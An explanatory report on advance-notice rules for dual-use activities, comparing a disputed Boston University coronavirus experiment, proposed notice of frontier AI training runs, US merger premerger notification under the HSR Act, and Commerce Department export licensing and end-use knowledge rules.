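# Advance notice of planned activities in dual-use technology regulation

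## What an advance-notice rule is and how it works

An advance-notice, or pre-notification, rule legally requires someone to tell an authority about an activity before it begins. Companies must give notice before a large merger or the manufacture of a new chemical, and laboratories must do so before certain work with modified microbes. This is often less demanding than a licensing requirement, since the filer may not need permission. Notice also comes earlier than an incident report, which is filed after something has gone wrong. Several of these rules concern dual-use technology, which has legitimate uses but can also cause serious harm through misuse or accident.

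A dispute in October 2022 shows what happens when a funder gets no advance notice of an experiment. A team at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid coronavirus, made by giving the original strain the spike protein of the Omicron variant. To find out why Omicron made people less ill, the researchers had infected laboratory mice with the hybrid, which killed 80 per cent of them. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had paid for some of the team's tools but learned of the hybrid through press coverage, according to CIDRAP's *Lab-made SARS-CoV-2 study prompts gain-of-function questions*. Emily Erbelding, who directed the institute's microbiology division, said her staff would have wanted to discuss the plan "in advance" and could have put it before a federal review committee, according to The Hill's *NIH looking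 into Boston University's COVID-19 research*. The experiment was over by the time the institute learned of it, though NIH could still examine whether its rules had applied and ask who had paid.

The university replied that it had owed no notice because its own money had paid for the experiment, and The Brink's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request* reports that it later confirmed this to NIH. Its safety committee and the city's health commission had both approved the work. Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* reports that the team's director conceded the reporting rules were "a murky world". Nobody was harmed, and the hybrid was less lethal than the original strain, which kills every mouse of the type the team used. Some scientists told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) that a review would probably have let the experiment go ahead. The case is good evidence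 of how an authority can lose its chance to ask about an experiment in advance, though it is weak evidence of danger.

### Why before and not after

"Dual-use" has two senses. In US regulations it has meant items with both commercial and military or weapons-proliferation applications; elsewhere it covers anything that serves both beneficial and harmful purposes, as *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) points out. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives chemicals, biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology as examples. The wider sense suits notice rules better, because a laboratory leak can cause harm without military use or malicious intent.

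In AI, a notice would cover a training run, the process in which a model learns from data, using many processors for days or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable models of its time, though each law sets its own criteria. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on such companies' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

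Reporting after the event works well enough when money or repair can put the damage right, but not when a pathogen escapes or someone steals an AI model, since the thief keeps a working copy. Governments often learn what an AI system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Belfield calls this untenable when the system's capabilities could cause serious harm or someone could steal the model.

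Authorities also need time to prepare, even for activities they do not want to stop. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) notes that safety testers can plan their staffing if they know when a training run will end, and that police, cyber-defence agencies and schools can prepare for a model's release. In December 2026, for example, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades and cited private disclosures from AI companies, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been talking to the government since the summer. They had not broken encryption but believed that they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials therefore had months to work on the problem before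 the public warning. What else they did with that time is disputed. VandeHei writes that the administration asked the companies to pause the work, while the NSA has pushed back on reports that it made such a request, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

An inspector can see a building but can learn of a plan only from the people who made it. Belfield notes that before governments began to require or negotiate disclosure, they first heard of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. He argues that notice places little burden on a developer, because the company already knows when, where and how it will train. He also accepts that release dates and cost structures are commercially sensitive and that security details could help an attacker, so he would send some of the information only to governments. His argument about the burden is persuasive for a project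 that takes months and has a planning staff, but it applies less easily to a virologist who changes an experiment halfway through. Researchers in that field have told Zimmer and Mueller that they worry about paperwork slowing down routine work.

### Four forms of rule

Notice rules differ most in what happens between the filing and the start.

Under a notice-only rule, the filer may begin as soon as the notice is sent. *Directive 2009/41/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) has such a rule for work with genetically modified microbes in class 2, the second-lowest risk class. If a laboratory has already notified its premises for class 2 work or higher and has met any consent requirements, it may start a new class 2 project immediately after sending the new notice. The authority gains a record of who is doing what and where, and it can ask questions or send an inspector,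 but it has no time to object before the work starts.

A notice-and-wait rule provides that time. The filer must wait for a fixed period and may then begin unless the authority acts. US law on new chemicals worked this way until 2016. A company that wanted to make or import a chemical missing from the official inventory filed a premanufacture notice with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Bloomberg Environment explains that the company could go ahead if the agency took no action within 90 days. The waiting period still gave the agency leverage. Companies filed 40,151 premanufacture notices from 1979 to June 2016, and the EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* list 1,729 consent orders and 2,082 notices that companies withdrew "in face of action". Starting before filing, or before the waiting period has ended, is called gun-jumping.

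Under prior approval, an activity is forbidden until the authority approves it, for example by granting a licence. For microbes of class 3 and above, the European Parliament and Council require the authority's written consent before work begins. At premises with an earlier notification for such work, the authority can have up to 45 days to decide. The activity stays forbidden if the authority doesn't reply, which makes the rule expensive to run. Congress moved the US rule on new chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in this direction in 2016 by requiring the EPA to reach a finding on every new chemical. The agency had previously made determinations on only about 20 per cent of submissions, and its workload rose roughly fivefold, according to the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. A legislature that makes the same change without adding staff is likely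 to create a backlog.

A forecast declaration is a periodic report of everything the filer plans for a coming period, such as the next six months or year. Inspectors of chemical and nuclear facilities rely on these declarations, which let them schedule visits and later compare the forecast with what the facility did. The declaration does not in itself delay any single project.

Governments can combine these forms or move from one to another as the danger grows. Belfield sketches such a path for AI. Developers would at first notify the government of a planned training run. Later they would submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do, and eventually they might need approval.

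### The parts of a rule

Whatever its form, a notice rule has eight parts, and a drafter who leaves one out has usually left the filer to decide it.

| Part | What the drafter must settle | How an existing rule settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Which person or body owes the notice | The European Parliament and Council place the duty on the user of the laboratory premises |
| Threshold | The size or danger above which the duty applies | US law covers chemicals missing from the inventory, with exemptions for small volumes |
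| Trigger | The event or state of mind that starts the duty | In the EU, a plan to use premises for modified microbes for the first time |
| Contents | What the notice must tell the authority | The EU has separate lists for new premises, class 2 work, and class 3 or 4 work |
| Clock | When the notice is due and how long the filer waits | The EPA generally takes 90 days, or 30 for low-volume exemptions |
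| Powers | What the authority may do once it has the notice | The EPA can impose conditions through a consent order |
| Checks | How the authority finds false notices and missing ones | US chemical makers file again when manufacture begins |
| Penalty | What a failure to file, or a false filing, costs | US rules on listed pathogens such as anthrax carry legal penalties |

The Boston dispute involved at least four of these parts. The federal policy on risky pathogen research applied to work with federal funding, so it was debatable who had to file for an experiment paid for with the university's own money. A grant application triggered the policy, and officials did not generally apply it to experiments that scientists conceived after the grant. There were hardly any checks. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Zimmer and Mueller that nobody was in charge of scanning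 the medical literature. Gillum and Vogel (2022) complained that many of the policies in this field were guidelines with no enforceable penalty. Scientists and officials argue most about the threshold, but wording it better would not have fixed any of these problems.

### Early triggers and late ones

The hardest part of the rule to draft is the trigger, the point at which the duty to notify begins. If the duty begins when someone first intends to do the work, the authority will receive notices about many projects that never happen, because people change their plans. A trigger just before the work begins makes the notice reliable but leaves little time to use it.

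For chemicals in the US, the EPA counted 40,151 premanufacture notices and 14,206 commencement notices, or about 35 per cent as many. Commencement notices are short second filings which report that a planned activity has begun. Companies withdrew 2,082 premanufacture notices under pressure from the agency, which explains only about a twelfth of the gap. The agency's figures do not explain the rest, which may include products that failed commercially and some that were still on their way to market. Whatever the reasons, a regulator that requires notice early will spend much of its effort on activities that do not go ahead, and without commencement notices it would not know which had begun.

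A 1973 case about nuclear power concerned the opposite risk. The US Atomic Energy Commission was developing the breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes. Federal law required a detailed environmental statement for major government actions, and the Commission argued that a statement on the whole programme would force it to look into a crystal ball. The trial judge said that no statement is needed when all that exists is E = mc² and that one is due well before a thousand reactors are running, and asked where in between it becomes due. In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), the appeals court for the D.C. Circuit wrote that it was "pulled in two directions," because a statement written too early rests on guesswork, but by the time an accurate one can be written, it may be useless because the investment has already closed off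 the alternatives.

They proposed to weigh four things: how likely the technology was to succeed and how soon, how much meaningful information already existed, how far spending was ruling out other options, and how severe the effects would be. They found that the statement was due on each count. The programme was costing more than $100 million a year, and the Commission had already given Congress cost-benefit projections that ran beyond the year 2000. Outside nuclear law too, an organisation that can forecast a project for its funders can usually forecast it for a regulator.

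In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected the balancing test and tied the duty to an actual proposal for action. This is easier to apply because a proposal leaves a dated document. Drafters of notice rules similarly tend to choose an event to represent the intention, such as a signed agreement, a grant application or the first use of a building. However, a filer who controls the event can postpone it.

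How early a notice can be given also depends on what it must contain. An environmental statement is a long analysis, and the court was right that nobody can write a good one at the start. A notice that gives only a name, a place, a rough size and an expected date can come much earlier. A rule can therefore require a little information early and more later, with a commencement notice at the end to screen out abandoned projects.

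### Why mergers belong in the comparison

Merger law, though unrelated to dangerous technology, is a useful example of a long-running notice-and-wait system. Since the late 1970s, companies planning large mergers in the United States have had to notify the government and wait, usually for thirty days, before they close the deal. The wait matters because once two companies have combined their staff, factories and secrets, a court can hardly separate them again. Planned mergers can also collapse, so officials and lawyers have had to work out when a plan is firm enough to report, which documents prove that, and how to penalize companies that start combining before the wait is over.

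The comparison with mergers is imperfect because a merger needs at least two parties and ends in a contract, whereas a company can decide to start a training run, or a laboratory an experiment, without contracting with anyone.

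## Reporting a merger before it closes

The American rule on merger notices comes from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (the HSR Act). Companies send the notice to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice, which share the work of challenging mergers that would reduce competition. Companies reported 2,555 transactions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to the preliminary counts in Robinson's *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (2026).

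### Which deals count

The main test is the value of the target's shares and assets that the buyer would hold after closing. Congress set thresholds of $50 million and $200 million in the Act, and the FTC adjusts them every year in line with gross national product. The adjusted figures below took effect on 17 February 2026 and come from Steptoe & Johnson's *FTC's 2026 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds*.

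| Value the buyer would hold | Do the parties have to file? |
|---|---|
| Up to $133.9 million | No |
| Over $133.9 million and up to $535.5 million | Generally only if one side has annual sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million |
| Over $535.5 million | Yes, whatever the size of the parties, unless an exemption applies |

The middle row has a gap. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, if the target is not a manufacturer and sells less than $267.8 million a year, only its assets count towards the $26.8 million figure. A large company could therefore pay $400 million for a young consulting firm with few assets and not have to give notice.

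It is harder to avoid filing by buying in stages, because earlier purchases count towards the total. eCFR's *Part 803—Transmittal Rules*, the online text of the filing regulations, gives the example of a company that buys $75 million of assets from a seller and another $175 million two months later. The first purchase needs no notice, but the company must file for the second because it brings the total holding to $250 million. When a contract leaves the price of some assets open, the buyer's board or its delegate must estimate their fair market value in good faith, so whether a purchase meets a dollar threshold can depend on judgement.

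According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees*, a deal is subject to the thresholds in force when it closes, but its fee depends on the filing date. A $130 million purchase was above the 2025 minimum of $126.4 million, but the parties did not have to give notice if they closed after the 2026 thresholds took effect. The buyer pays the fee, which ranges from $35,000 to $2.46 million.

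### Signed papers and a sworn intention

The HSR Act forbids merging companies from closing until they have filed a notice and observed a waiting period. It sets no filing deadline that runs from the day they decide to merge or the day they sign. The regulations set the earliest point at which the companies may file, and since they usually want to close quickly, they have a reason to file soon after it.

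The parties to a negotiated deal can file once they have signed a contract, an agreement in principle or a letter of intent. A letter of intent is a short document that sets out the main terms and often leaves the parties free to withdraw. Each filer must submit an affidavit, a sworn statement, that the parties have signed one of these documents and that the filer intends in good faith to complete the transaction. If the filer is a corporation, an officer or director certifies the notice.

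The signed paper gives the agencies a date and a second party who knows whether the deal is real. But two companies could sign a loose letter only to find out whether the government would object, so the oath makes a named person vouch for what the company intends. The agencies still cannot observe that intention directly, but they can compare the affidavit with the company's other documents if they become suspicious.

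A letter of intent can leave most of the deal unsettled, however, and the agencies then have thirty days to analyse a transaction whose outline may change. The FTC tried to fix this in the rule that created its 2025 filing form, which required parties without a final agreement to submit a dated document with enough detail about the whole transaction, such as a term sheet (a list of the agreed terms) or a draft agreement. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) had required only the signed document and the statement of intention, and the courts have since restored that rule. The eCFR still printed the added requirement in August 2026, so readers can easily miss the change.

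A buyer may acquire shares without a signed agreement with the target, either on the stock market or through a tender offer, which is a public offer to buy shares directly from their holders. In either case, the buyer must write to an officer of the target, identify itself, state which class of shares it intends to buy, and attach a copy of the letter to its affidavit. A bidder in a tender offer must also have announced its intention publicly.

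The regulations are strict about the wording of that letter. A buyer does not give valid notice by writing that it "may acquire 100 percent" of the shares, depending on market conditions, or by offering to buy "up to 55 percent", because both phrases are compatible with buying nothing. A buyer can instead state a present good-faith intention to buy more than a named threshold amount and add that it may go higher. This gives the agencies a firm minimum and leaves the buyer some freedom over how much it finally buys.

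Of the deals that merger law covers, these one-sided purchases are the most like a plan made by a single organisation. But they still involve an outsider, because the target has its own interests and has a copy of the letter.

### The documents and the fight over the form

The form covers the companies' businesses and revenues and the terms of the deal. Its most revealing part is probably Item 4, which requires filers to submit studies and presentations that their officers or directors used to judge the deal, if these discuss competitors, markets or expected savings. People wrote those papers to help their company decide, usually before they were thinking about what a regulator would like to read. A filer who cannot supply something must explain why, say who has it, and name the people who searched for it.

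The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements*, a final rule issued in October 2024, greatly enlarged the premerger notification form. The FTC's *HSR Form Updates* explains that the rule gave buyers and targets separate forms for the first time, and that it changed what companies had to report but not which deals were reportable. The new form took effect on 10 February 2025.

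The rule had been in force for a year when a federal judge in Texas struck down all of it on 12 February 2026, in a suit brought by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, according to Reed Smith (2026). The HSR Act lets the FTC demand information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a deal may break the antitrust laws. The judge held that the rule failed this test and that the FTC had not shown a rational relationship between the rule's benefits and costs. Mondaq's *Merger Filing Update* reports that the FTC itself estimated that complying would cost roughly three times as much as with the old form. On the FTC's figures, the new form would have cost about $139.3 million across the 3,514 filings of fiscal 2023, or nearly $40,000 each.

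The FTC appealed and asked for the new form to stay in force during the appeal. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit refused on 19 March 2026, and the agency returned to the old form, as Bromley, English and Todaro explain in *FTC Reverts to Old HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denial* (2026). The FTC still accepts the 2025 version from anyone who chooses it. The appeal is on hold until 31 December 2026, according to MLex's *Court stays proceedings in US FTC appeal of US Chamber win* (2026). The old form therefore applies in early December 2026, and nobody has to attach a term sheet or draft agreement to a letter of intent.

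The agencies still want a longer notice. In March they asked the public whether the 2025 form had helped them find harmful mergers sooner and decide faster which deals needed a full investigation. FTC (2026) calls the previous form, now nearly fifty years old, insufficient for modern mergers and says the agency is considering a new rule. The questions put to the public are sensible, but the FTC would have been in a stronger position if it had answered them before tripling the cost of filing. An agency that expects to ask for more information later should keep a record of the cases in which a short notice misled it.

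### Thirty days, or much longer

The waiting period starts when the agencies have received completed notices from both parties, or from the bidder alone in a tender offer. It lasts 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer, but the agencies can end it early. If they do nothing, the parties may close when the period ends.

To block a merger during this period, either agency has to ask a federal court for an injunction. Under the U.S. Code, the agencies may still challenge a merger after the wait has expired, even if they looked at the notice and took no action. They therefore do not have to reach a finding on every filing, but this leaves companies with some uncertainty.

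When 30 days are too few, either agency can issue a second request, which is a demand for more documents and data. It must do so before the first period ends. The parties must then wait until 30 days after they comply, or 10 days for a cash tender offer, and only a court can extend the wait further. Much of the delay therefore depends on how quickly the companies produce documents. A company that finds the demand unreasonable can petition a senior official who has no direct responsibility for the case.

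Reviews can take even longer than this timetable suggests. On 2 December 2026, the FTC and several states sued to block Cintas from buying UniFirst, a rival supplier of work uniforms, for $5.5 billion. Both companies had certified two months earlier that they had substantially complied with their second requests, Robinson reports. Companies often sign timing agreements promising not to close for longer than the statute requires, because they would rather persuade the agency than fight it in court. The Justice Department introduced a standard version in July 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews*. It has also begun to offer a narrower, targeted second request.

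A notice expires one year after the waiting period ends. A buyer that has not reached the notified threshold by then must file again and wait again before crossing that threshold. If a company leaves a second request unanswered, its notice expires 18 months after the agencies received the notice. In the regulations' example, two companies shelve their deal when business conditions change, and the buyer leaves its filing in place in case the deal revives. The filing still expires after 18 months.

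The Act also keeps companies' filings confidential. The agencies may not release a filing under freedom-of-information law and can make it public only where it is relevant to an administrative or court proceeding, although Congress may see it. Companies would probably put much less in writing if a competitor could read their plans a month before closing.

### Shares bought solely for investment

An investor may buy up to 10 per cent of a company's voting shares without giving notice, whatever their value, if it buys them "solely for the purpose of investment". The FTC's regulations define this as having no intention of taking part in the company's basic business decisions, which is harder to check than the percentage. Two funds can therefore buy the same number of shares, and only the one that intends to influence the management has to file.

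The best-known dispute over this exemption concerned ValueAct, an investment firm with a reputation for pressing companies to change their strategy. In November 2014 Halliburton and Baker Hughes, two of the largest oilfield service companies, announced that they would merge. ValueAct bought more than $2.5 billion of shares in the two companies, relying on the exemption. The Justice Department sued in 2016, alleging that the firm had meant from the start to influence both companies, including over the merger. The evidence included ValueAct's contacts with the companies' executives and what it had told its own investors about its strategy. ValueAct disputed the government's reading of the exemption but settled for $11 million, then a record for an HSR violation.

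A year earlier the FTC had brought a similar case against the hedge fund Third Point over shares in Yahoo. The agency noted that the fund had been sounding out candidates for Yahoo's board and for chief executive while it claimed to be a passive investor. Third Point settled without a fine.

Because both cases settled, no court decided how much contact with management turns an investor into a participant. The cases do show that the government can enforce a test of intent when there is evidence of it. A fund has to explain its strategy to the people whose money it manages, and it can hardly influence a company without talking to anyone there. An investor who bought first and formed a plan a month later would be a much harder case. The exemption could also become narrower. According to Paul Weiss (2026), the agencies are considering whether to cut back several long-standing exemptions, and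 doing so could affect foreign investors and real estate deals in particular.

### Gun-jumping and the daily penalty

A company can break the waiting rule before a merger formally closes. If the buyer starts to run the target's business before the waiting period ends, the agencies treat the acquisition as having already happened.

In January 2025 three oil companies, XCL, Verdun and EP Energy, agreed to pay $5.6 million, the largest American penalty for gun-jumping at the time. Verdun had signed a $1.4 billion agreement in July 2021 to buy EP, and XCL, which shared management with Verdun, was to take over EP's operations in Utah. According to the FTC's complaint, the agreement gave the buyers immediate control over many of EP's everyday decisions. The buyers stopped EP's plans for new wells, and XCL began to deal with EP's customers in Utah, where the two companies competed. This lasted about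 three months, until the companies changed the arrangement. The FTC later allowed the purchase on condition that EP's Utah business went to another buyer.

Merger agreements routinely forbid the target to do anything drastic before closing, such as selling its main factory, because the buyer wants to receive the company it agreed to pay for. The agreement in this case also restricted the target's ordinary business. The signed contract, which made the planned merger reportable, also contained much of the proof of the breach.

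The Act originally set a maximum penalty of $10,000 for each day of violation, which inflation adjustments have raised to $53,088. The figure did not go up in 2026 because a government shutdown had kept federal statisticians from producing the October 2025 price data the adjustment depends on, and the law provides no alternative, as Vought explains in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026). The law firm Akerman still gave $53,088 as the daily maximum after the government announced its largest HSR settlement in August 2026. The government has to go to court to collect the penalty, and individual officers, directors and partners can be liable as well as the company.

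At that rate, a year in violation would cost a buyer about $19.4 million, less than 2 per cent of the price of a billion-dollar company. A buyer in a very large deal might accept that cost if it were sure to face only one count. Repeated violations could cost much more, as in the case of the private equity firm KKR.

The Justice Department (2025) accused KKR of 16 violations in deals from 2021 and 2022. It counted more than ten thousand days of violation in total, which would carry a penalty of over $530 million at the current daily maximum. KKR agreed in August 2026 to pay $250 million, more than twenty times any earlier HSR penalty. According to Cooley's *DOJ Announces 'Historic' $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026), KKR allegedly altered documents in its filings for eight transactions, left out required documents in ten, and failed to file at all in two. The settlement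 is still before the court, with a deadline on 22 December 2026, according to Robinson.

Most of these allegations concern defective notices, and only two concern missing ones. The distinction matters less than it might seem, because the waiting period starts only with a completed notice. If a filer holds back a damaging document and then closes, the government can argue that the waiting period never began and that the penalty has grown each day since closing. That risk gives companies a reason to submit all their Item 4 documents. Without it, a company could submit only harmless ones and hope the government raised no objection within thirty days.

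### What happens below the threshold

Two studies have looked at what companies do when a deal is too small to require reporting. The first uses Congress's decision in December 2000 to raise the minimum size of a reportable deal from $15 million to $50 million, effective the following February. Reported transactions fell from 4,926 in fiscal 2000 to 1,187 in fiscal 2002, according to the agencies' annual reports, although part of the drop came from the end of a merger boom.

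Thomas Wollmann, in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), compared deals exempted by the higher reporting threshold with larger ones that companies still had to report. The larger deals serve as a control because they took place in the same economy but were unaffected by the new threshold. He also separated mergers within an industry from mergers across industries, because those within an industry are more likely to reduce competition. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors in that size range then rose sharply relative to the comparison groups.

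The agencies kept their full power to challenge these mergers and lost only the advance notice and the waiting period. The result is strong evidence that a regulator seldom acts on deals nobody reports to it, and that companies respond to that inaction. It doesn't separate the effect of the notice from that of the wait, because both ended together. It also doesn't show that the additional mergers raised prices. Industry codes are a rough guide to who competes with whom, and some of the deals may have been harmless ones that the paperwork had previously deterred. Wollmann's later work on dialysis clinics partly addresses the question of harm. He found that exempt purchases of local rivals mostly went unchallenged and that the quality of care suffered.

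The second study, *Killer Acquisitions* (2021) by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, examines whether companies adjust their deals to fit under the threshold. It followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies to test whether drug makers buy potential competitors to shut down their research. Projects bought by a company with an overlapping drug were about 23 per cent less likely to continue in development than those bought by a company without one. From this, the study estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in its sample were "killer acquisitions".

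Among deals priced close to the HSR threshold, purchases of overlapping projects clustered just below it, and the buyers seldom brought those projects to market. Purchases without an overlap showed no such cluster. That contrast is the most persuasive part of the evidence, since every buyer would like to avoid the filing fee and a month's delay, but only those buying overlapping projects had reason to fear a review.

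The study can't establish the motive behind any single deal, because drug projects often fail for scientific as well as commercial reasons. Few deals fall in the narrow band around the threshold. Nobody can say how common the practice is in other industries, which are harder to observe than drug development, where trials leave public records. Lowering the threshold would probably move the cluster. Some competition authorities, including Sweden's and Italy's, can instead order companies to notify them of a particular deal that falls below the usual thresholds.

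## Licensing exports by end user and end use

Merging companies swear to their own intentions, but an exporter has to tell the government what a customer abroad will do with a product. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control dual-use exports from the United States. The regulations generally require a licence before a restricted export. Most American exports don't need one, and exporters are responsible for working out whether theirs do.

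### From the product to the application

Suppose an American company wants to sell a machine tool to a car-parts factory abroad. The factory wants it to make engine parts, but the tool is precise enough to make parts for uranium centrifuges too.

The company first classifies the tool using BIS's Commerce Control List. Its entries set technical limits, such as how accurately a machine positions its cutter, and give the reasons for control, such as nuclear proliferation. A company that can't place its product on the list can ask BIS for a ruling. *Part 750*, the chapter of the regulations on licence applications, gives the bureau 14 days to answer.

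The company then looks up the destination in a chart that matches countries with reasons for control. The same tool may need a licence for one country but not for another. The company also checks the buyer and the other parties against the government's lists of restricted organisations. The best known is the Entity List, and exports to an organisation on it may need a licence even when other buyers in the same country can receive the same products without one. Finally, the company asks what the buyer will do with the tool, because some uses require a licence whatever the product. If any of these checks shows that a licence is needed, the company files an application that names the parties, describes the item and states the end use.

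### Ninety days on paper

BIS must decide the application, or refer it to the President, within 90 calendar days of registering it. In the first nine days, its staff check the classification, ask for missing documents, and either decide the case or refer it to other departments. These include the Department of Energy, which is mainly concerned with nuclear proliferation, and the Department of Defense, which is mainly concerned with national security. If the departments disagree, the case can go through three increasingly senior committees.

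| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| Other departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| The chair of the Operating Committee settles a disagreement | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department may appeal again | 5 | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
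| A department may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

A department that wants to refuse the licence must give reasons and cite the legal basis. If it sends no reasoned recommendation within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection. The exporter must still wait for the licence, however late BIS is. This arrangement is useful for any prior-approval rule that involves several agencies, because a slow agency loses its chance to object, but the activity still can't start without a decision.

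The 90-day clock can stop while the applicant answers questions, officials check the buyer, or the US government consults other governments or seeks their assurances about the end use. It also excludes the 30 days' notice to Congress required for some exports to countries that the US designates as supporters of terrorism. The deadline therefore limits how long officials may hold a complete application, but a company can't use it to predict when its licence will arrive.

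If BIS intends to refuse an application, it must write to the applicant within five days of deciding, explain why, and say what changes might allow approval. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final 45 days after the letter, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

### What the licence rests on

A licence covers only the item, end use and parties that the application described. It generally lasts four years, and for physical goods it also caps the quantity and value. BIS can attach conditions, and the exporter must notify the parties bound by them in writing. For the machine tool, a condition might bar the factory from reselling it or moving it to another site.

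BIS relies on what the applicant tells it when it issues a licence. Under the regulations, a false or misleading statement in the application voids the licence from the day of issue. The rule makes no exception for an exporter who passed on a customer's lie in good faith, so exporters have a strong reason to question their customers before applying.

An honest statement about the future can also turn out wrong. The factory may intend to make car parts, then lose its main customer and take work from a missile builder. The officer of a merging company who swears an affidavit can find out what the company intends, but the exporter of the machine tool can only ask the factory about its plans.

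Before deciding on a licence application, BIS can order a visit to the buyer, called a pre-licence check, to confirm the buyer's identity and the application's description of it. After shipment, officials can visit the buyer's factory to see whether the exported machine is there and what it is making. Both kinds of visit need the cooperation of the buyer and the host government. If either prevents a pre-licence check, BIS takes that into account in its decision, which gives the buyer a reason to cooperate.

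That reason is weaker once the tool is installed. BIS can revoke a licence without notice and order back a shipment in transit, but it can hardly repossess a machine installed in another country. It can refuse the next application or put the factory on the Entity List, but either step matters only to a buyer that still needs American goods. The bureau is seeking $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, according to S&P Global (2026).

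### Notice without a licence

For some products, BIS uses a notice-and-wait rule instead. A company that sells certain encryption products can send the bureau a technical description and generally ship them 30 days later without a licence. The wait can be longer because the regulations, as of August 2026, let BIS put an encryption review on hold.

BIS created a similar route in October 2023 for certain less powerful or consumer-grade advanced chips going to China. The exporter gave notice at least 25 days before shipping, and BIS used the time to decide whether to require a full application. BIS has rewritten its chip rules several times since, so an exporter has to check that the exception still covers its chip and its customer.

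Advance notice and a short wait work for products that officials can judge largely from their design. They work less well for the machine tool, because its danger depends mostly on who uses it.

### When a suspicion counts as knowledge

Some export controls apply to any item that will be put to a particular use. The EAR's rule on nuclear uses, reproduced in a version from about 2005 in Chan Robles' *Title 15*, covers all items subject to the regulations and all destinations except a list of exempt countries. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the item will be used, directly or indirectly, in certain nuclear activities. An ordinary vacuum pump that is not on any control list can therefore need a licence. Similar rules cover missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and military intelligence.

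Such a rule would catch almost nobody if "know" had only its everyday meaning, because people who buy pumps for a secret weapons programme don't usually disclose their purpose. BIS therefore defines knowledge, in section 772.1 of the regulations, to include both positive knowledge that something exists or is substantially certain to happen and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness if an exporter consciously disregarded facts it knew or wilfully avoided learning more, for example by telling its sales staff not to ask about end use.

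The words "future occurrence" matter for advance notice because under them a person can legally know about something that has not happened yet and that someone else will decide. BIS used this definition in the reporting rule for AI training that it proposed in 2024.

How high the probability has to be is less clear. BIS's *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" and judging exporters by what a reasonable person would have realised. That would have set a clearer and probably lower threshold of one half. The regulations still used "high probability" in August 2026. Under either standard, exporters must estimate the probability from limited information about someone they don't know.

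BIS helps with that estimate by publishing a list of warning signs, called red flags. A buyer may refuse to say what a product is for, order something that doesn't fit its business, or turn down the installation and training that such a machine normally needs. These signs aren't proof, since a factory may decline training because it already owns similar machines, but the exporter has to ask about them. If the answer doesn't explain the red flag, BIS expects the exporter to hold the shipment or apply for a licence. An exporter that ships anyway leaves evidence that it was aware of a high probability of a restricted use, and that awareness is enough for the end-use rule to require a licence.

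In July 2025, the Justice Department and BIS announced a $140 million resolution with Cadence Design Systems, an exporter of chip-design software, over sales to China, according to NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025). Cadence had supplied a customer whose name was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university on the Entity List. The company pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and settled separately with BIS. The BIS settlement depended not just on what Cadence actually knew but on what it had "reason to know", including its awareness of a high probability. NYU's article describes this as an escalation in how BIS uses its definition of knowledge. Because Cadence settled, the case is better evidence of what BIS will allege than of what a court would accept.

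Criminal liability requires wilful conduct, which is harder to prove. The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For large sales, the maximum therefore rises with the value of the sale, unlike the daily penalty in merger law, which does not rise with the size of the merger.

### Letters that settle the matter

BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which notifies it that it needs a licence for a particular product, customer or use. The requirement then no longer depends on what the company knew or how it interpreted the warning signs. HSF Kramer notes that BIS sent such letters to the chip designer Nvidia in 2025 about exports of some of its products to China.

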